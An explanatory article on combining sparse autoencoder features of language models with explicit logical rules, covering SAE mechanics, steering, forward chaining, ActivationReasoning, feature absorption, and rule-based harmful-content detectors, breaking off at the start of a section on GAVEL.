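# Reasoning with explicit rules over the interpretable features of language models

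## Features, rules and the question of combining them

Large language models compute with long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network trained on those numbers, turns them into a short list of features, many of which match concepts with ordinary names, such as a colour or a city. Some researchers now use these features in explicit if-then rules. A program checks which features are active in a text and applies the rules to derive conclusions, which some systems then feed back into the model. This approach is part of neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with formal logic.

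### Activations and neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector (list of numbers) of fixed length. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 entries. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the stream of activations to a shared memory, because each layer adds its output to what is already there instead of overwriting it. This is why it makes sense to describe an activation as a sum of parts.

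Reading an activation one number at a time, or one neuron at a time in the layers that produce it, looked hopeless in 2023. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. The paper gives a likely cause as superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work because only a few features are active at any moment.

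The case against neurons has weakened since then. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons have one main meaning. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), he puts the share at about 70% in a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model; in 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of that model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. The dispute matters less for writing rules, because a rule needs some readable unit to refer to, and a neuron with one clear meaning would do as well as an SAE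 feature.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation h and produces a longer list z, with one entry for each feature in the SAE's dictionary:

z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

The decoder turns z back into an approximation of the activation:

ĥ = b + Dz

Here W and D are matrices, and b and c are lists of constants; the SAE learns all four in training. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Entry i of z is the strength of feature i at that token, and column i of D is the feature's decoder direction, the vector it contributes to the sum. Nearly all features have strength zero at any given token and so contribute nothing.

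A toy example has an activation with two entries and a dictionary of three features: "bridge" with direction (1, 0), "red" with direction (0, 1) and "Korean text" with direction (−0.6, −0.8). The constants are zero, and the encoder scores each feature by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. For h = (3, 2), the scores are 3 for bridge, 2 for red and −3.4 for Korean text, which ReLU turns into zero. The decoder then computes 3·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1) and returns (3, 2) exactly. For h = (−1.2, −1.6), bridge and red have negative scores, which become zero, Korean text scores 0.72 + 1.28 = 2, and the decoder again returns the original activation. Three features therefore fit into two numbers, but neither number can be interpreted alone, because bridge and Korean text both affect the first, and red and Korean text both affect the second.

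Features that share numbers interfere with each other when they occur together. A Korean text about a bridge, with a true strength of 2 for Korean text and 3 for bridge, has the activation (1.8, −1.6). The encoder gives bridge a strength of 1.8 and Korean text only 0.2, so it almost misses the second feature. With thousands of dimensions, features can have directions that barely overlap, which makes the interference milder. Still, this interference is why the method depends on few features being active at once.

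Training pushes the SAE towards that condition by minimising the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths in z. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that with no penalty the SAE could reproduce its inputs without separating anything, while a heavy penalty leaves few active features and a poor reconstruction. The penalty also makes the surviving strengths too small, so a popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops it and keeps only the K largest entries of z.

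Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Within a year, Anthropic and OpenAI had applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Ready-made SAEs now exist for many open models. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, lists sets for Gemma 3, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and others.

Training does not name the features, so a person or another language model reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and proposes a label. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat the label as a hypothesis to be tested on new texts that include near misses. They distinguish three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the label is accurate, that the model itself computes with the feature, and that the feature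 is useful for some task.

### Steering

Researchers can also use decoder directions to steer a model. They add a vector to the activation while the model runs, h′ = h + αd, where d is a direction and α sets the strength. The later layers compute from the altered activation, and the output changes. In the toy dictionary, raising "red" by 3 turns (3, 2) into (3, 5). Anthropic demonstrated steering in May 2024 with a chatbot called Golden Gate Claude. As Lee (2024) recounts in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, the company added the vector of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to the model's internal representation of every word, and the chatbot then worked the bridge into its answer to any question. Successful steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model ordinarily relies on that direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe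 an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed the answer through a pathway that had been inactive before the intervention.

### Propositions, rules and forward chaining

Logic works on propositions, which are statements that are either true or false, such as "This text mentions a bridge." Joining two propositions with "and" gives a new one that is true only when both are true. Joining them with "or" gives one that is true when at least one of them is, and "not" reverses a proposition's truth value. An if-then rule lets us infer its conclusion when its conditions hold. When they don't, we can't infer anything from the rule, and the conclusion may still be true for some other reason.

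The textbook section *Propositional Definite Clauses* restricts rules to one or more simple propositions joined by "and" as the conditions, and a single simple proposition as the conclusion. A clause with no conditions is a fact. Conditions joined by "or" can be written as separate rules, since "if A or B, then C" splits into "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", but the restriction excludes "not".

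Forward chaining applies rules to the known facts, adds whatever follows to the facts, and repeats. Consider three rules:

1. If San Francisco, then California.
2. If California, then USA.
3. If Bridge and San Francisco and USA, then Golden Gate Bridge.

Suppose a text establishes Bridge and San Francisco. On the first pass, only rule 1 applies, and it adds California to the list. Rule 3 can't apply yet because USA isn't on the list. The second pass adds USA, so rule 3 applies on the third pass and adds Golden Gate Bridge. A fourth pass adds nothing, so the program stops. The chain took three hops, where a hop is one rule application. Poole and Mackworth (2010), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 5.2*, call the final list a fixed point. The program always reaches a fixed point when the number of propositions is finite, since every pass except the last adds at least one proposition.

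Poole and Mackworth also prove that the procedure never derives a false conclusion if all the rules are true. Suppose it did, and take the first false conclusion on the list. The conditions of the rule that produced it were all true, because they came earlier. But a rule with true conditions and a false conclusion is false, which contradicts the assumption. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold if a rule is false. Rule 3 is false because San Francisco has another great bridge, the Bay Bridge to Oakland, and a text about that bridge meets all three conditions. The program would conclude Golden Gate Bridge from such a text, even though it made no logical error.

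Rules with "not" among their conditions need more care, because a simple program treats "not USA" as true whenever USA is missing from the list. If the program has the rule "if Bridge and not USA, then Abroad" in addition to the three above, it will conclude Abroad on the first pass, before it has derived USA, and Abroad will wrongly stay on the list. Systems that allow "not" therefore have to decide when to evaluate it. They usually wait until they have derived everything that could affect whether USA is true.

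### What each side lacks

An SAE outputs a set of numbers for each token. If the features for bridges, San Francisco and the USA are all active, the SAE outputs a number for each but does not combine them to infer the Golden Gate Bridge. Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, call SAE features "passive" for this reason. The word describes the SAE better than the language model, whose later layers keep computing from the same activation and may well make the inference on their own. But a user cannot add a rule to the SAE that makes a particular inference happen every time its conditions hold.

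A set of rules has the opposite limitation, because the solver that applies them can derive conclusions but cannot read text. The solver is an ordinary program that can apply thousands of rules without error and list the ones that led to each conclusion. It needs statements such as Bridge and San Francisco to be given as true or false, while an activation holds only graded quantities spread over shared dimensions. The question is whether features, once a threshold on their strength has turned them into true-or-false statements, can serve as the terms of rules, so that the solver derives conclusions the SAE alone would not.

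The solver's conclusions depend on accurate detection. In the example above, if the detector misses San Francisco, the solver cannot derive California, USA or Golden Gate Bridge, and the omission cannot be seen from the logic alone. For a conclusion to influence the model's answer as intended, steering must also work. Neither step strictly requires the model itself to compute with the feature. Accurate detection and effective steering would be enough for a useful system, but they would not show how much of the reasoning takes place inside the model.

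ActivationReasoning (ICLR 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to build such a system on SAE features. It works in three stages. The first builds a dictionary of concepts, each with a name, a function that computes a score from SAE features, and a threshold. A person can choose the features by hand, but usually a procedure finds them from labelled tokens, for instance by looking for features that are stronger on tokens labelled "bridge" than on the rest. The second stage runs while the model processes a text. It scores every concept at each token, or across the whole text for concepts like sarcasm that no single word carries, and counts a concept as true when its score passes the threshold. In the third stage, a solver applies rules that a user has written with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", chaining forward until no new propositions follow. People can inspect the resulting list of detected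 and derived propositions, or the system can use it to steer the model towards a conclusion. The paper's running example is Rule 3 above, applied to a dictionary that has Bridge, San Francisco and USA but no Golden Gate Bridge. Helff and colleagues attached the system to Llama-3.1-8B after layer 23, with a ready-made SAE of about 262,000 features, and to Google's Gemma-2-9B after layer 20, with one of about 131,000. They think any method that extracts readable concept signals from activations could replace the SAEs.

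## Treating a feature as a true-or-false statement

ActivationReasoning turns feature strengths into the true-or-false statements that rules need by scoring each concept and comparing the score with a threshold. Helff and colleagues offer a choice of scoring functions:

- A single feature, whose strength is the score.
- A weighted set of features, whose score is the weighted average of their strengths.
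- A shallow decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about feature strengths and ends in a probability that the concept is present.

To choose the features from labelled tokens, the system computes for each feature i

dᵢ = (average strength on tokens with the concept) − (average strength on all other tokens)

A single-feature concept uses the feature with the largest d, and a weighted set uses the k features with the largest values. A standard learning algorithm builds the tree from the same labelled tokens. The threshold τ is the value that maximises balanced accuracy:

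½ × (share of concept tokens with score ≥ τ + share of other tokens with score < τ)

Ordinary accuracy would be a poor measure. Few tokens in a text are about bridges, so a detector that always answered "no" would nearly always be right, even though its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The labelled data consist of six tokens, and three SAE features are relevant.

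| Token | Bridge? | "Bridges" | "Large structures" | "Dentistry" | Average of first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bridge" in "the bridge over the bay" | yes | 7 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| "bridge" in "a stone bridge" | yes | 8 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| "viaduct" | yes | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| "bridge" in "a dental bridge" | no | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| "tower" | no | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| "lunch" | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bridges feature has an average strength of 5 on the Bridge tokens and 1.67 on the others, so its d is 3.33. For large structures d is 2, and for dentistry it is −1.33. A single-feature concept uses the bridges feature because it has the highest d. With a threshold of 6, this concept accepts every Bridge token except the viaduct and rejects all the other tokens, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83. A weighted set of the two best features, with equal weights, accepts the viaduct at a threshold of 2, but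 it also accepts the dental bridge. At a threshold of 3, it rejects both. Its balanced accuracy is 0.83 at either threshold.

A decision tree can get all six tokens right. It first checks whether the bridges feature is active. If so, it accepts the token unless the dentistry feature is also active. If not, it accepts the token only when the large structures feature has a strength of at least 4. A tree that fits these six tokens perfectly can still misclassify a seventh, but in Helff and colleagues' test on unsafe text, the tree did better than the weighted set, which did better than the single feature.

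Whether it scores single tokens or the whole text, the system subtracts the threshold and replaces negative results with zero:

Token level: A(c, t) = max(score of c at token t − τ, 0)

Whole text: A(c) = max(average score of c − τ, 0)

If one token in a ten-token sentence scores 5 for Bridge and the others score 0, a threshold of 2 makes Bridge true at that token but false for the sentence, whose average score is 0.5. The solver receives only "true" or "false", so a score just above the threshold counts as much as one far above it.

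### Detecting colours

To test detection on the Llama and Gemma models, Helff and colleagues built Rail2Country, a dataset of short texts describing trains whose cars have the colours of a national flag. One version names the colours, and the other replaces some of the colour names with similes, such as "painted like a tomato" for red. The table shows how often each method detected the right colour.

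| Method | Llama, named | Llama, similes | Gemma, named | Gemma, similes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single SAE features | 95% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Selected feature sets | 100% | 93% | 100% | 91% |

The zeros suggest that the single features respond to colour words rather than colours. The selected sets do much better, though the simile percentages are averages over only ten expressions. On Gemma, nine of the ten reach 100%, but "like a banana" reaches only 12%. On Llama, the lowest are "like fresh snow" at about 76%, "like a lemon" at 78% and "like a banana" at 81%.

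Helff and colleagues chose the colour features using validation data separate from the test texts. But the validation data also include similes, so the choice may have favoured features that respond to mentions of tomatoes and rubies. Useful further tests would check whether the same sets detect red in a new comparison, such as "like a fire engine", and how often they indicate red when a text mentions a tomato for some other reason.

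Detection also depends heavily on how many features the system uses. PrOntoQA is a set of true-or-false questions about invented creatures ("Each zumpus is a wumpus"), so guessing would give about 50%. With 3 features per concept, ActivationReasoning on Gemma answered 38% of the one-hop questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 59% with 5 features and 94% with 7, then fell to 92% with 9 and 82% with 11. Accuracy also varied with the number of features kept at each token, from 81% with one to 94% with two and 66% with three. Questions with three or five hops gave almost the same results at every setting, so the losses come from detection rather than from the chain of rules.

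Performance is sensitive to the feature counts, although Helff and colleagues describe it as stable across a broad range of settings. It is stable for the threshold, where results with the automatic choice and a hand-picked value differ by 0.1 percentage points on one-hop questions. It also seems stable for the layer, since moving the SAE from layer 20 to layer 18 or 22 gave 93.7% and 93.3% on Rail2Country with named colours. The paper's results table gives the best combination as 7 features per concept and 2 per token, but its description of the setup gives the reverse. Anyone adding new concepts will probably need labelled examples for tuning as well as for finding the features.

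### Concepts and propositions

Even a perfect detector for "fast" would establish only that a text is about speed. We would expect it to be active in all of these sentences:

- Alex is fast.
- Alex is not fast.
- Sam said that Alex was fast.
- If Alex is fast, she will win.
- Is Alex fast?

Only the first sentence states that Alex is fast. Suppose a system has the rule "if Alex and Fast, then Winner" and counts each condition as true when the matching concept is active. It will conclude Winner from all five sentences. The error comes from reading "the concept Fast is active" as "Alex is fast", not from the solver, which applies the rule correctly each time.

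Chalmers (2025) draws the same distinction in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Conceptual interpretability identifies the concepts a system is using, such as "cat" or "Golden Gate Bridge", while propositional interpretability identifies propositions and the system's attitude to them. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we know which proposition it is, we may not know whether the system believes it, has it as a goal, or is supposing it for the sake of argument.

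Chalmers is interested in what the model believes or wants, whereas a rule about a text usually depends on what the text asserts. These can differ, because a model can represent a claim in a text without accepting it. Still, the sentences about Alex pose a similar difficulty. "If Alex is fast, she will win" contains the whole proposition that Alex is fast but doesn't assert it. A detector for the proposition would therefore still have to distinguish an assertion from a supposition or a report of what Sam said.

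Chalmers thinks that some SAE features may represent propositions, for example that a piece of code is unsafe. But he rules out a feature for every proposition because there are too many. A thousand names and a thousand adjectives already give a million statements like "Alex is fast". He also discusses probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, which can serve as detectors for individual propositions. Researchers have used them to detect whether a key was in a chest in a small simulated world, and whether a black tile was on a particular square in the board game Othello. However, each proposition usually needs its own probe, and training requires cases in which someone knows whether the proposition is true.

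Negation may be the easiest part of the problem, because models appear to represent it separately. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of sentences that were identical except for a negation. In each of three models, they found a single SAE feature that was stronger on the negative sentences. They then added or subtracted its decoder direction while the model translated. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding it inserted a negation into the translations of 84% of positive English sentences, and subtracting it removed the negation from 91% of negative ones. The feature was less effective on Vietnamese, where it removed the negation in 57% of cases. The corresponding features in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B had success rates of at least 91% in all four main languages.

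A system could have a concept "Negated" alongside "Fast". In Llama-3.1-8B, the negation feature is active on words within a negated phrase, so both concepts could be true at the token "fast". In Gemma-3-4B, the feature is active on the negation word itself, so the system would still have to work out which word "not" applies to. For example, "Alex is not slow but fast" contains both "not" and "fast", but "not" applies to "slow". Another, practical obstacle is that the Llama feature comes from layer 13, while ActivationReasoning reads layer 23. Nguyen and colleagues studied only verbs with an explicit negation, so their results don't cover prefixes such as "un-" or verbs such as "fail". They also didn't test quotation or supposition, which would need their own detectors.

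ActivationReasoning's PrOntoQA results do not depend on solving these problems for the background facts. Helff and colleagues gave the solver those facts and rules in logical form, including "if zumpus, then not fast", so they needed the detectors only for the question.

An inactive feature is also weak evidence that something is false. An inactive "fast" feature, for example, may only mean that the text doesn't mention speed. *AbsTopK* (2025) points out that ordinary SAEs also do not allow negative strengths. If a model represents fast and slow as opposite ends of one direction, the SAE has to split them into two features or lose one end. The paper proposes an SAE that allows negative strengths, so one feature can cover both ends. ActivationReasoning introduces another source of false negatives by keeping only the strongest features at each token. If it keeps two, the third counts as absent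 however strong it is. These problems matter most for rules with "not" among their conditions, because such rules turn a missed detection into a new conclusion.

### Wrong names and missing cases

The label on a feature may not match what activates it. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although its strongest activations are consistently on the word "forever". A rule about permanence that relied on this feature could easily miss a permanent job or an everlasting peace. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes the opposite error, a feature that covers "too" both in "it was too hot" and in "me too". A concept called "Excess" that used this feature would be true in a text that only expressed agreement. The paper's training method gives each meaning its own feature.

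ActivationReasoning's selection method may favour features that track particular words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used a similar comparison of averages to find features that seemed to represent reasoning. They then inserted a few words associated with each feature into texts that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. They suggest that the SAE's sparsity penalty is partly responsible, because it discourages using many features. An SAE can represent a recurring word such as "wait" with one feature, but it would need many to represent all the different ways of reasoning through a problem. The problem should be less serious for "red", where the word is good evidence of the concept, than for sarcasm or hate speech.

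Some features may have no useful name. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examined which words each feature makes the model more likely to output. Averaged over the layers of Gemma-2-9B, about 26% of features promoted a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". That figure depends on where Liu and Deng set their cut-offs, and a feature can have a clear meaning without promoting particular words, so it is not an estimate of how many features are meaningful. Still, we can't assume that every feature corresponds to a statement. ActivationReasoning avoids much of this problem by starting with a concept and looking for features that fit it.

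Even a feature with an accurate label can miss some cases. As dictionaries get larger, features often split. For example, a feature for mathematics may become separate features for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". A rule can cover both cases by joining the features with "or", as in "if lowercase L or capital L, then starts with L".

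Absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most words starting with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its decoder direction included a "starts with S" component. Deleting the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but the effect was no longer significant when they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction beforehand. The apparent "starts with S" feature therefore meant "starts with S and is not the word 'short'".

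Training produces this result because it lowers the penalty. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions s and u, each of length 1. The activation for the word "short" is then s + u. An SAE with one feature for each direction reproduces it by activating both features at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. Suppose instead that the "short" feature has the direction (s + u)/√2. That feature alone can reproduce the activation at strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is equally good, so training favours the second SAE, in which "starts with S" stays inactive on "short".

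Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss when one feature occurs only when another does. They observed absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their results suggest that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE is not enough to remove it.

Absorption is awkward for rules because it happens where one concept implies another, and people often write rules about those relationships. A "California" feature might be inactive on "San Francisco" because the San Francisco feature already includes the California direction. The rule "if San Francisco, then California" would fill this gap, as would a weighted set for California that included the San Francisco feature. But someone would have to know about the gap or happen to have written the right rule.

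The available features also depend on the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. They found that features in a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one, and showed that dictionaries are incomplete. They recommend that researchers who keep using SAEs choose the dictionary size to suit the task. Whoever picks the SAE therefore partly chooses the basic terms of the rules, and a rule written for one dictionary may need new features in another.

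### Do the detectors need SAEs?

The labelled examples that ActivationReasoning uses to find features could also train a probe directly on the activations. Chanin and colleagues found that no SAE feature identified first letters as well as a probe did.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a tweet was happy. Their SAE method picked the features whose average strength differed most between the two answers, much as ActivationReasoning does, then learned a weight for each. They compared this with five standard methods trained on the original activations, including logistic regression, which learns one weight for each entry in the activation vector.

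For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they selected an SAE method for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE methods to the options slightly reduced average test performance. Adding them also gave no average benefit when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other. When some of the labels were corrupted, logistic regression on the activations did at least as well on average as the SAE method.

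The SAE methods often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance because they were in another language. This part of the study used the same Gemma-2-9B SAE as ActivationReasoning, so it is relevant to the colour similes. When the task was to detect the phrase "living room", one of the eight chosen features had a label about objects and materials used in scientific experiments, and keeping only the most relevant feature improved the results. But when the task was to identify politicians, all eight features worked better than one. The best number of features varied between tasks, which fits the PrOntoQA results.

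Helff and colleagues compared their colour detectors with single SAE features but not with probes trained on the same labelled tokens, so their results show that careful selection helps, but not that the features have to come from an SAE. The better argument for SAEs is that people can inspect the detector. If it is a weighted set of three features, someone can read the three labels and notice that one concerns laboratory equipment. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could provide many of the same insights, such as revealing errors in a dataset.

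SAEs have a clearer advantage when nobody knows which concepts to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recommend them for such cases in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. A researcher could use an SAE to find a concept worth writing a rule about and then train a probe to detect it.

### Features designed around logic

Another option is to change the SAE so that its features respect logical relationships. *TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for relationships such as "a cow is a mammal". It uses a stack of SAEs, one for each level of a taxonomy that the researchers supply in advance. Their animal taxonomy has 18 animals at the lowest level, six groups at the middle level and two at the top.

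Training questions have labels only for the lowest level of the taxonomy. To train the level above, the system adds up the probabilities it assigns to the members of each group. If it gives "cow" a high probability, the total for cow, antelope and bat will be high, and the next SAE learns to activate "mammal". This directly discourages the gaps that absorption creates, where a general concept is inactive even though one of its subtypes is active.

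TaxoSAE identified the higher-level group correctly 31.3 percentage points more often than the best baseline on questions about abstract concepts absent from training. The gain was up to 37.9 points for specific concepts absent from training. For example, after training with "honeybee" but not "beetle", TaxoSAE could recognise questions about beetles as questions about insects. An SAE without the stacked structure detected the concepts equally well when Guo and colleagues gave it labels for every level, but it did not keep the levels consistent with each other.

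These experiments used GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which are far smaller than the models in ActivationReasoning. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 to make sure it had learned all the relevant facts. In their readout tests, they checked which concept was most active at each level. This shows which of the listed animals fits a question best, but applying a rule also requires detecting when none of them fits.

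Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, use features as symbols without judging whether each one is true or false. They aim to match entries across formal systems with very different notations, such as the same theorem in the proof assistants Lean, Metamath and HOL Light. Their method describes each entry by its SAE features and looks for the candidate with the most similar description. It needs no thresholds or labelled pairs.

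Matching entries by their features requires ignoring features that are active on nearly every entry. Yang and colleagues multiply the strength of each feature by log(N/(1 + n)), or by zero if that is negative, where N is the number of entries and n is the number on which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, a feature active on 9 of 1,000 entries gets a weight of about 4.6, and one active on all of them gets zero. Without this step, a feature for "mathematical or programming notation" was among the five largest contributors to 99% of the matches they examined.

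They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the correct answer, so that 1 is perfect. Using Gemma-2-9B and the same SAE as in ActivationReasoning, they obtained the following results for theorems written in Lean:

| Method | Lean to Metamath | Lean to HOL Light |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.210 | 0.539 |
| SAE features, unweighted | 0.095 | 0.493 |
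| SAE features, weighted by rarity | 0.661 | 0.898 |

With Gemma, the weighted features beat the original activations on all 12 tasks, which covered tables, programs, ontologies and other formal systems. This is a counterexample to the view that SAEs never help with practical tasks, although a model trained specifically for retrieval did better still on formal mathematics, scoring between 0.97 and 0.99. ActivationReasoning discounts shared features more crudely. When it builds its concepts, it gives priority to features unique to one concept, and in some of the Gemma experiments it uses only those.

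Similarity is weaker than the relationships logic needs. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the method had to match the Chinese term for "has first name" with its English equivalent, but it ranked "has name" first. The feature that contributed most to both matches was "variable names in programming code". Everyone who has a first name has a name, but someone who has a name may not have a first name. A rule that treated the two terms as the same symbol would allow the inference in both directions.

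## Single-step Boolean rules over features

The simplest rule combines a few true-or-false statements about a text using "and", "or" and "not", then returns a verdict such as "unsafe". The verdict doesn't trigger any further rules, so the solver needs only one pass. Researchers have mostly tried such rules as filters for harmful content, where the obvious test is to measure the share of harmful texts and the share of harmless texts that each rule flags.

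### All, any or enough

Aswal and Hudelot (2025) tested several rules on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, in *LLMSymGuard*, later retitled *ConceptGuard*. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the attention outputs of the model's first layer, using 1,500 harmful prompts. Only 473 features had more than minimal average strength. They discarded 339 of these that responded mainly to punctuation, function words or boilerplate, such as the "here" in a phrase that opened every prompt. The remaining 134 responded to meaningful words.

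The test used 250 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. A feature counted as active at a token when its strength passed a threshold, which for most rules was the feature's average plus 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations.

| Rule | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All 134 features active somewhere in the prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Any feature active | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least 8 activations in the whole prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
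| At least 10 activations in the whole prompt | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| At least 8 features active on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |

The "all" and "any" rules fail partly because they combine so many features. If the features were independent and each was active in 95% of harmful prompts, all 134 would be active together in only 0.1% of them. An "any" rule over 134 independent features would flag 91% of harmless prompts even if each feature was active in only 1.8% of them.

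A deeper problem is that the features lack specific meanings. A rule such as "if A and B, then unsafe" is useful when A and B each mean something definite, but all 134 features responded to several kinds of harm: 131 to illegal activities, 87 to hate speech, 74 to privacy and 70 to misinformation, with many responding to all four. Joining two of them with "and" doesn't single out any recognisable kind of text. Each activation is only weak evidence that something is wrong, and counting activations is a sensible way to combine that evidence.

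Counting active features can work better than requiring any or all of them. Suppose ten independent features are each active in 60% of harmful texts and 20% of harmless ones. Requiring at least one flags nearly all the harmful texts but also 89% of the harmless ones. Requiring all ten flags only 0.6% of the harmful texts. Requiring at least five flags 83% of the harmful texts and 3% of the harmless ones. Real features tend to be active together, so each extra activation adds less evidence than in this example.

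A rule that counts features is still Boolean, since "at least 8 of 134" means "these eight, or those eight, or …". Written out, the rule would have about two trillion alternatives, too many to read. When it flags a prompt, the explanation is only a vote count rather than a reason. Aswal and Hudelot leave rules for particular kinds of harm to future work and acknowledge that features with several meanings make unambiguous rules hard to write.

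The best rule would also be hard to use as a filter. If one prompt in 100 were harmful, only about 4% of the prompts it flagged would be harmful. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier of the same size from Meta, flagged 39.2% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. The rules' figures are the best results from a search over thresholds and counts, so they overstate the rules' performance if the search used the test prompts.

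An "any" rule can work well with more selective features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a toxicity filter for Alibaba's Qwen3 models that flags a text if any of up to ten features is active at any token. The features are those with the largest values of

Δ = (share of toxic texts in which the feature is active) − (share of clean texts in which it is active)

On 500 toxic and 500 clean English texts, the filter reached an F1 score above 0.90 in both the 1.7B and the 8B model. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the filter flags, and 1 is perfect. The score is slightly inflated because it comes from the layer that performed best on the test texts. The filter needed no trained weights, and using more than a very few features helped little.

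Aswal and Hudelot trained their SAE and sorted its features using only harmful prompts, so a feature that was just as active on harmless text could stay in the set. They also used the first layer, where features mostly respond to individual words, whereas the Qwen filter worked best in the middle to late layers.

### Fourteen ways to be unsafe

ActivationReasoning's safety test also uses one large "or". BeaverTails is a dataset of questions and answers labelled for 14 kinds of harm, and Helff and colleagues wrote one rule for each kind, such as "if Terrorism, then Unsafe". Using Llama-3.1-8B, they built the detectors from about 3,700 labelled examples and tested them on 3,000 others. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%.

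| Detector | Average of 14 categories | Terrorism | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE (most active feature) | 57.9% | 52.2% | 52.9% | 50.7% |
| One selected feature | 73.4% | 52.2% | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| Set of five features | 79.2% | 72.4% | 79.7% | 51.1% |
| Decision tree | 83.0% | 86.0% | 70.7% | 62.0% |

A rule with a single condition outputs its detector's result unchanged, so the rise from 57.9% to 83.0% comes entirely from better detection. More than half of the rise comes from choosing one feature by comparing texts with and without the concept, instead of taking the feature with the highest activation.

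The decision trees contain some logic, which a learning algorithm produced. They apply up to five tests in a row, so they can express conditions like "slurs and not an educational context". Helff and colleagues use hate speech to illustrate why a concept might need this kind of structure, but it is one of the few categories in their results where the tree did worse than a weighted set, by nine points. The trees' largest gains over the sets of five features were for terrorism and misinformation.

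Every method except the tree performed close to chance on misinformation. Helff and colleagues attribute such weak results to the SAE, which seems to have no features that match the category well. This is plausible because whether a statement is misinformation depends on facts about the world, not just on its topic or tone.

The averages also don't show how well the 14 rules would work as a single filter. If the rules were joined with "or", the filter would flag a text whenever any one rule did, so false alarms would accumulate. If each rule wrongly flagged 10% of harmless texts, independently of the others, the 14 together would flag 77% of them.

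### GAVEL

In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) wrote rules that combine several conditions, and trained a detector for each condition instead of looking for SAE features. They say they avoided SAEs because SAEs are expensive to train and aren't guaranteed to contain the concepts a policy needs.

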